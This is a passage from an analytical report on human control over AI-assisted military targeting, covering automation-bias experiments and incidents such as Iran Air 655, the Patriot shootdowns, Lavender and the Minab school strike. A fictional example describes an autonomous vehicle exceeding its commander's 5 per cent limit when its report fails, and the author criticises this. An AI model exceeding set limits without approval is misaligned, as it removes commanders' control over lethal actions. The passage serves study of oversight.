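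5. They surround the people and machines with larger layers: connected systems, organisations, societies, the Earth and space. Physical, cognitive, ethical and legal dimensions run through all of them.

In the diagram of the strike on the rig, the knot in the middle is the officer's ten seconds at the screen. The training images, the no-strike list, the harm limit and the officer's instruction are on the left, and the damage assessment, the inquiry and any correction to the rules are on the right. This layout makes it harder for an investigator to look no further than the last person who used the system. But the diagram has no scale for measuring how much control anyone had, and because the model extends as far as outer space, it gives little help in deciding which of many influences to fix first.

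Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish direct control in the present from indirect control through earlier decisions. Their example of direct control is the link between the White House Situation Room and the raid on Osama bin Laden, which let the president call off the mission while it was under way. Rules of engagement are indirect control, because people write them in advance, then train others in them or build them into machines for later use. The effect of such rules becomes less predictable as time passes and situations become more complex. Eventually, they concede, most people involved would no longer call this effective or meaningful control.

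### "Judgment" and "command" as alternatives

The US Department of Defense prefers the term "appropriate levels of human judgment" and uses it in its directive on autonomy in weapons. As van Diggelen and colleagues quote it, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment over the use of force. Judgment concerns how a person assesses an attack, whereas control also covers what the person can change. A commander may judge an attack carefully on Monday but be unable to stop it on Tuesday after a family moves into the building. Even an officer who has a working stop button may lack the information that would justify pressing it. The UN group's phrase seems better because it includes both words.

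The word "appropriate" is useful because it can apply to very different systems. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may have to fire before anyone can study a picture, while a planned attack on a warehouse can wait. The word's weakness is that the force using the system may also decide what is appropriate. The United States sought flexibility on this point at the UN talks in September 2026, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

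Hepworth and colleagues go further and would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They borrow the idea from mission command, in which a leader states the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Their term comes from an earlier paper by Devitt, who proposed modelling instructions for machines on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

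Hepworth and colleagues favor the change because they think that control suits machines with little autonomy and that close supervision loses the speed that forces buy autonomous systems for. They add that constant supervision needs a reliable radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and that armed forces already know how to delegate to people they cannot watch. They respond to fears of an accountability gap by saying that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment.

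Their main example is a fictional rescue. An attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery, and air defences keep rescue aircraft away. The commander puts the soldier in an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes three routes: one fast but exposed, one partly hidden, and one well hidden but slow. The commander picks the partly hidden route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey.

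Dust on the track could reveal the vehicle, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the path, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the news arrives partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

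Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as disciplined initiative, which is expected of a good subordinate under mission command. The story shows how delegation could work, but its happy ending is not evidence that it would. The commander had said when the vehicle should report but not what it should do if the report failed, so that decision was left to the software. Stopping to wait could kill the patient in a rescue, whereas waiting to attack a parked vehicle usually leaves time for another look, and a program that exceeds its limits could kill a drilling crew. A commander would therefore need a different default for attacks, such as holding fire when the link fails.

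The comparison with a human subordinate also fails on accountability. A force can question and punish a lieutenant who exceeds orders, but not a vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and they refer instead to the commander's confidence in them. They look for accountability in the controls of the whole military unit. That could work if the unit had already named the person who answers for the machine's limits. Otherwise, even if the unit has been declared accountable, investigators may trace a long series of decisions without finding a person who is responsible.

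Command has a narrower use in decision support, mainly in the search for targets, because a person still approves the attack. A commander might tell the software to find launchers that threaten a town and let it choose which roads to scan. The commander's intent would then shape the list of targets, but the officer approving the attack would still need the means to judge each one.

### Who could have stopped the strike?

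One objection to spreading control over a system's whole life is that several people can each have a little influence over an attack without any of them controlling it. In this case, contractors labelled the training pictures last year, a lawyer wrote the hospital rule in March, a commander set the harm limit last week, and an officer had ten seconds today. An auditor would find a human decision at every stage. But the contractors, lawyer and commander were not there when the rig appeared on the screen, and the officer had neither the time nor the information to recognise it.

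Boardman and McNeish partly answer this objection by pointing out that real-time control is sometimes impossible. An enemy may cut communications, a missile may arrive too fast, or there may be more machines than people can supervise. Limits set beforehand may then be the only control available. This answer works well for a ship's defensive gun but poorly for a vehicle parked beside a warehouse, where a force that allows ten seconds has usually chosen to do so.

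A better reply is that earlier decisions determine whether the officer will have any control at all. Imagine two headquarters with the same software and the same number of staff. At both, testers discover that the classifier sometimes mistakes drilling rigs for launchers. The first headquarters records this in an annex to the test report, which the officer never sees. At the second, the testers tell the people who write the rules, and they add a new one:

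*If a civilian object scores more than 0.05 on the same image, hold the target until a legal adviser has examined the picture.*

The rig's second label is "drilling equipment", with a score of 0.07, so the rule holds the target. The adviser recognises the mast and pipes in the image and refuses the strike. Both headquarters have people involved at every stage, but only the second gives someone the knowledge, time and authority to stop this attack. The life-cycle view is still defensible against the objection if its earlier measures put such a person in place, or if the circumstances really do rule one out.

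This kind of control takes staff. If a third of nominated targets trigger the rule and each check takes five minutes, 60 nominations a day would require 100 minutes of an adviser's time. At 5,000 a day, the capacity that Manson reported for Maven, the checks would require about 139 hours, or 18 advisers working eight-hour shifts. A force that could not spare those advisers would have to nominate fewer targets or accept that some approvals were nominal.

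## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The legal adviser at the second headquarters recognised a drilling rig in a picture that the software had labelled a rocket launcher. Experiments can show how likely real staff are to catch such a mistake. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, acting on wrong advice, and errors of omission, failing to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves trust. The same headquarters can show both tendencies, for example by approving a strike on the rig and then ignoring a correct warning that the next target is a clinic.

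### Advice on aircraft and drone strikes

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

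Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If that is right, a short introductory course could make officers trust the software more. However, the main measure counts every change of answer, so a switch may have been a mistake or a sensible correction.

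*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a robot gave deliberately random advice. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and participants could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile.

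In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent at first to 54 per cent after a disagreement. In the second, run online with 423 people, participants reversed 67 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes. Its humanlike manner explains little, because people still reversed 65 per cent of the time with a machine that gave its answers in a text box.

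Participants who changed their answers had been less confident, averaging about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept theirs. Changing a guess because a competent partner disagrees is reasonable, but their mistake was to assume competence without evidence, since nobody told them during the task who had been right. They also couldn't check the symbol again, because it had disappeared. An officer looking at a blurred shape that could be an unfamiliar machine is in much the same position.

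### Cadets, trainee officers and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the correct answer from the picture.

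| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (modelled) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but they were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was close to chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The difference persisted after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of military training from other differences between the groups, including the three years between the surveys.

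People probably missed the machine's errors more often than the table suggests. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following wrong advice only if they switched to it, so their measure of automation bias left out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the machine and kept their answer.

The study's figure for algorithm aversion, by contrast, appears too high. It is about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. But the count appears to include people who already agreed with correct advice and had no reason to change their answer. The 702 people each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, so one would expect about 1,560 easier rounds with advice. The analysis has 1,592, so it can hardly have been limited to rounds where people disagreed with the advice.

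Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice in the experiment was correct. Giving more weight to software described as well tested is a good habit only if a force's test reports are honest and apply to the place where it is using the software.

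The Australian experiment with cadets as gunners found that AI labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets shot the right people. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that 81 trainee officers each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. In one breakdown of the clear footage by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 78.6 per cent of decisions were correct with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones.

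The results were less reassuring for the camera, which had an unusual shape. When the footage was clear, the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, trainees had an estimated 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if the object was a rifle, but 32 per cent if it was the camera. They often shot someone who was holding a camera, and a correct label did not measurably help. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the software after its first error. They remained confident in their own decisions even when these were wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, especially where the differences between labels were smaller.

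The largest military study also found distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when they expected heavy civilian harm. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

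If people approve fewer strikes recommended by software, they may be rejecting good and bad recommendations alike. The reported results show a preference about where recommendations come from, but they don't show how many false targets people would have noticed.

### Does a readable chain of rules help?

None of these experiments tested a military hybrid system, so they don't show whether the green lines on the officer's screen would expose a false label or make it more convincing. Research on explanations gives some reason to worry that the lines would make it more convincing.

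In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap in approval between software and human analysts. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A reader commenting below it describes the added explanation as three points of source data for each strike. Higher approval is an improvement if the recommendations are sound, but if they are false, the explanation has helped persuade people to approve a mistake.

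Approval rates alone cannot establish whether people catch the machine's mistakes. In an invented example, an officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound and 10 are false.

| What the screen shows | Sound targets approved | False targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| An explanation that merely reassures | 81 | 6 | 87 |
| An explanation that exposes errors | 81 | 1 | 82 |

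Both explanations stop people from distrusting sound targets, and total approvals differ by only five. But the reassuring explanation doubles the number of false targets approved, while the other cuts it by two thirds. An experiment therefore has to include recommendations the researchers know to be false and report how many participants rejected them.

People may trust an AI more when they can see it following rules. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a training scenario in which drone operators accepted AI advice more readily if the AI followed ethical principles than if it disregarded them. It is sensible to respond to a system's conduct in this way, but a list of passed legal checks could earn the same trust for a target whose label is wrong. Kahn and colleagues also conclude from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that explanations that are too simple or too demanding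 can make misplaced trust more likely. Three green lines are a very simple explanation, while the full record behind them may be too long to read in ten seconds.

Written rules did feature in a study of medical decisions. For van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, seven health professionals sorted simulated pandemic patients into intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment. They first worked alone, and then tried three ways of working with a software agent:

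- The agent gave advice, and the person made every decision.
- The agent handled routine patients and passed morally difficult ones to the person, who could change this division.
- The agent made every decision according to values the person had stated beforehand, and the person could only watch.

The second and third designs used a readable formula. A patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. The participant's answers about age, profession, gender and family could each add or subtract 0.25. A total of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, and at least 1.5 meant the ward. If a participant gave priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents, a severely ill retired teacher without children would score 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and go to the ward. Each answer might seem harmless on the questionnaire, but together they would keep this patient out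 of intensive care despite the severe symptoms.

A person who read the explanations might notice such a result and object, but most participants made little use of them during the task. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read", although participants rated explanations as useful when asked afterwards. In the first design, many participants took advice that differed from their opinion as a signal to change it. They thought the advice represented what doctors generally decide, and one said this allowed him to ignore the explanation altogether, but the agent had learned from ten people who were not experts.

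The study had seven participants, relied mainly on interviews and presented the designs in a fixed order, so it cannot estimate how common any of this is. It does suggest a specific danger with hybrids, that an officer may treat a green line as the judgement of the lawyer who approved the rule, although that lawyer never saw the picture.

A readable record can expose a bad rule but not a false label like the drilling rig's. An experiment on hybrids would therefore need to include both kinds of fault and compare a screen that shows the rules with one that doesn't. This would show whether seeing the rules helps people catch bad rules but makes false labels harder to catch.

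### Speed, rare errors and fading skills

Explanations take time to read, so they are the first thing people drop under time pressure. In the triage study, a participant watching the fully automatic agent said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". When the work was divided and the agent took the routine patients, five participants found it hard to keep an overview, partly because the agent's decisions used up beds they might need. Software that clears the easy targets could create the same difficulty for an officer who must still account for aircraft, munitions and the total harm to a district.

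In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time and more heavily obscured pictures, so the increase cannot be attributed to time pressure alone. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues, though not from an experiment, that a pilot choosing quickly from a list of targets might overlook the one civilian aircraft on it. Reports of reviews in Gaza that lasted under a minute make such time pressure plausible. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes these short reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, demand for large numbers of targets and fatigue.

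Good software creates a different problem, because its errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If one recommendation in 100 is false, an officer who approves everything will be right 99 times and may work a whole shift without seeing a reason to check. In laboratory searches of luggage images, people likewise miss a larger share of the weapons when few bags contain one.

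Most of the experiments above gave participants wrong advice far more often than a force would tolerate in a fielded system. The Australian trainees saw mistakes early and became suspicious. An officer whose software has been right for three weeks has had no such warning and may be less cautious than the trainees were.

People's skills may also fade. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for losing the ability to make ethical judgements through lack of practice. An officer who has spent years approving targets that have already been checked might no longer notice that a street is crowded on market days. The argument is reasonable, but the surveys and simulations described here took minutes or hours, so they could not detect a loss that develops over years. A force could test for this loss by having staff judge some old cases without software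 every few months and comparing their results over time.

### What might help

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that officers form their own view before they see the machine's, either by giving them time to deliberate first or by showing the advice only on request. They cite work by Buçinca and others in which "cognitive forcing", meaning steps that make people think before they accept advice, reduced excessive trust in a task about planning healthy meals.

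Their own experiments show that making a judgement first is not enough to stop people deferring to a machine. All their participants had chosen an answer before the robot disagreed, and most still gave it up. The West Point cadets also answered first, but seldom switched to a wrong answer. They had visible features to check, and they were better at their task than people who were guessing. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much the first judgement helped.

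For targeting, the officer could first see the picture without its box, label or score and write down what the object is. The label "launcher" would appear only afterwards. The officer would still know that the software had chosen this picture, which is a hint in itself. But writing "vehicle with a mast, purpose unclear" would at least record a doubt for the officer to resolve. Writing takes longer than clicking, so the procedure is useless if the officer still has only ten seconds.

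Showing uncertainty has a more direct effect on behaviour, but a general warning doesn't help people tell good advice from bad. Describing the system as "still in testing" roughly halved how often cadets changed their answers, whether its advice was right or wrong. People followed Holbrook and colleagues' robot even though it said it was fallible, while the Australian trainees were told that labels could be wrong and largely ignored the labels. An officer needs a warning specific to each target. For example, "Launcher 0.91, drilling equipment 0.07" gives the officer a second possibility to look for in the picture.

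The wording of a machine's report may also affect how readily people question it. In a target-identification experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools* found that distrust was highest when an agent reported what it "thinks" a target is. The other conditions included one in which the agent reported having "marked" the target. The researchers suggest that "thinks" prompts people to ask why, but this is only a possible explanation because they did not test the wording separately from the way the agent shared the work. A further experiment could easily compare "the classifier estimates: launcher" with a plain "launcher" in an officer's display.

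Planted test errors would measure staff's attention and help maintain it. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A headquarters could add false targets to the queue, technically block any strike on them, and tell staff afterwards which ones they missed. The false targets would have to resemble real mistakes, such as a drilling rig labelled a launcher with every rule correctly applied. If they were obvious, staff could catch them all and still approve a strike on the rig.

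A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often an officer catches mistakes. An officer who catches 8 of 10 has an observed rate of 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 44 to 97 per cent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. At four planted errors a day, a headquarters would need 25 days to collect 100 results, and the results would be for the whole team rather than one person. Success in airports would not prove that the method works for targets, where staff must judge what an object is for as well as recognise it.

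A limit on cases per hour would give the other remedies time to work. Thirty an hour allows two minutes for each target, enough to write down a first view and compare one older picture. The triage study supports having a limit, since people under pressure left explanations unread, but it did not compare different limits and so does not show where to set one. A force could test this in an exercise by giving similar teams 30, 60 and 120 cases an hour with the same share of false targets. The useful limit would be the pace above which the number of missed errors begins to rise. A fixed limit would also need an exception for an incoming missile, and a commander could abuse that exception by calling every target urgent.

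### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Civilian results probably exaggerate some kinds of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. In all four studies without such evidence, experts did tasks from their own field. Several of the others relied on online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work and still showed the bias.

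This is a good reason not to apply Holbrook and colleagues' 58 and 67 per cent to trained targeting staff. They say that their task bears no resemblance to military procedures, and they call for studies with relevant experts. Their finding is more useful as a warning about what happens when people are unsure and have no independent evidence. Experts can be in the same position if the only picture they have is blurred.

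Using military participants makes the experiments more relevant to a headquarters, but a cadet completing a 12-minute survey for a little course credit still works under very different conditions from an officer on a night shift. The cadet has no superior waiting for the next target and faces no consequences for refusing a recommendation. The experiments mostly tested people alone, whereas a headquarters has analysts who may repeat each other's assumptions and lawyers who may correct them. Participants also knew that researchers were watching. Real danger could make officers more careful, or more willing to accept a recommendation that seems likely to protect their own troops. According to the same reader's comment on Schneier on Security, participants in the Israeli study who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

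Researchers have hardly tested errors of omission, where people overlook something the software failed to flag. In the aircraft experiments, people could change an answer only after receiving advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure what people do when the software gives none. An officer who rejects every false target might still miss a clinic that the detector never marked.

A force that wants to measure how often its own headquarters staff catch the machine's mistakes will have to test them with its own software, at the pace it expects in war. The exercises that CSIS cites in favour of Maven compared a cell of 20 people with a much larger one. Organisers of such an exercise could add false labels, faulty rules and unmarked civilian buildings, and count how many of each the 20 people find.

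## What do known incidents show?

Real incidents show some of what experiments leave out, because the people involved were tired, hurried or under fire. They cannot show how often errors occur, since armed forces rarely hold inquiries unless something has gone badly wrong. But a good inquiry can trace an error to its source, which may be a learned component, a written rule, a wrong or missing fact, or a person.

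### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their course, speed and height, but it could not identify their type. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that this still required human judgement. The ship's tapes show that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner stayed in its assigned corridor, climbed throughout and sent a civilian identification code.

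The crew nevertheless believed they were facing an F-14 fighter. One operator had aimed the ship's identification equipment, which reads codes from aircraft transponders, at Bandar Abbas airport, used by both civilian and military aircraft. He left it aimed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The equipment picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he attributed it to the airliner. Cox (2018), director of the US Navy's history office, adds in *The Fog of War* that a sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable and missed it. The room was dark, the flight's two airports were in different time zones, and the plane was 27 minutes late.

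Shortly before the ship fired, another operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Captain Will Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. Rogers, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft.

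Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have already decided what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The display design added to the problem because the large screens could not show height in real time, and Fogarty recommended adding it.

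Accounts differ on whether the software's reuse of track numbers contributed to the deaths. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about the aircraft using a track number that the computer had since given to a US Navy jet that was descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. He would then have received correct information about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty found no other aircraft sharing the airliner's number on the data link and ruled out such a mix-up. On his evidence, the fault was human. Neither account describes a component that used machine learning.

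The captain of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, but he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the crew of Vincennes, with their better radar, knew more than he did.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, sent the air-defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure, but Crowe advised against it and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He had told the press that Vincennes was in international waters, which he later admitted was untrue. The first public version of the inquiry report left out that the ship had entered Iranian waters. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour. American courts later dismissed lawsuits by the victims' families.

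### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, unlike Aegis, classified the objects it tracked. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software compared an object's flight path and other features with criteria that people had programmed. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado matched them when it began its descent. It also failed to answer the battery's identification signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery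 could not try a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The British board of inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing.

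Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the others more believable, and the operators grew "increasingly confident" that they were right. But the reports may not have been independent, as in the invented drone survey, where the second source repeated the first.

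The conditions of the war made false alarms likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles, compared with about 41,000 coalition flights. The Patriot system was designed for heavy missile attacks and operated largely automatically, but almost everything in the sky was friendly. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage. However, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) points out that two of the eleven engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, hit their own side.

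Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, traced the errors back many years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and the test results did not reach the people who trained operators. Crews practised routines until they performed them well and mistook this for readiness. The army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley found clear automation bias but warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had largely done what the army taught them.

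The inquiries emphasized different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of several contributing factors, along with the broad criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. A British coroner called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and the crew inadequately trained, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). The US military disciplined nobody for either shootdown, but it revised Patriot's software and training. The Defense Science Board called for operators to have more control.

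In the Tornado case, the public evidence shows that a written rule was too broad, a signal was missing and the operators' training discouraged doubt. In the F/A-18 case, the released summary does not explain why the system or its operators mistook the plane for a faster missile, so the original fault is unknown.

The two crews made opposite mistakes. The Vincennes crew believed each other over an accurate display, whereas the Patriot crew believed a wrong label. A general instruction to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but would not have saved the Tornado. Each crew needed a fact from a source it was not relying on. The Vincennes crew needed the airliner's height from the console, and the Patriot crew needed the Tornado's identity from someone who could see the coalition's flights.

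### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Public knowledge of Israel's targeting software comes mostly from journalists and their anonymous sources. Two programs have drawn the most attention in the war that began in October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly marks people.

Yuval Abraham (2024) described the second program in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It used signs learned from data on known members, such as changing phones often or being in a chat group with a known militant. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. The British magazine Prospect gives nearly the same figure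 and describes the result as a "kill list" made with very little human input.

The officers said that staff had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct, and that the army then approved the list for wide use. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at that pace and more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people marked did not belong to an armed group, and confirming that the target was male would have caught only the women among them.

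Abraham's sources said that some of the others had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. They said police officers and rescue workers could also be on the list because their patterns of communication resembled those of fighters. One would expect these errors from a learned component that relies on proxies, as the hypothetical program does when it treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status. The 10 per cent figure counts only people wrongly identified as militants. It does not cover cases in which the army attacked a lawful target in a way that caused excessive harm to the target's family or neighbours.

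Less is public about the Gospel's accuracy, and no error rate has been published. Its appeal was the number of targets it could produce. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

The Israeli military rejected this picture of Lavender in a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It added that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law. The military has been more open about the Gospel, which it has described as a tool that helps produce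 targets quickly for a human analyst to assess.

The denial and the officers' account are partly compatible. Written orders may have required an independent examination while staff under pressure gave each name 20 seconds. An inquiry could settle this by comparing the orders with the log of approvals, but no public inquiry is known to have examined either program, and nobody has publicly answered for errors in their output. If the officers are right, commanders knew about and accepted a learned fault in Lavender. Their testimony is serious and comes from several insiders, but outsiders have not been able to test it. No public document describes the parts of either program well enough to call it hybrid.

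### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude during the war, while Anthropic was in dispute with the government over military uses of the model.

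US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which War on the Rocks calculates left about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure is the average time between strikes. Staff had prepared at least some of the targets beforehand, so it doesn't show how long each review took. The speed of work on the target lists is a better sign of haste. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said Maven had cut this work from hours to several minutes.

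Two American Tomahawk missiles struck the elementary school in Minab that day. Reports of the number killed differ:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
- A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.
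- Klare gives more than 170.

The officials said that the site's record was false and that nobody had corrected it. American intelligence had classified the site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the school stood on land that had once been part of that compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and play markings on the ground. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff then entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

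Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. The staff may therefore have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, when the software was not required to provide one. This would be an error of omission, a kind that experiments have hardly tested.

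Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. The addition is consistent with the company's denial, because software can meet all its contract requirements and still lack a check that its users need.

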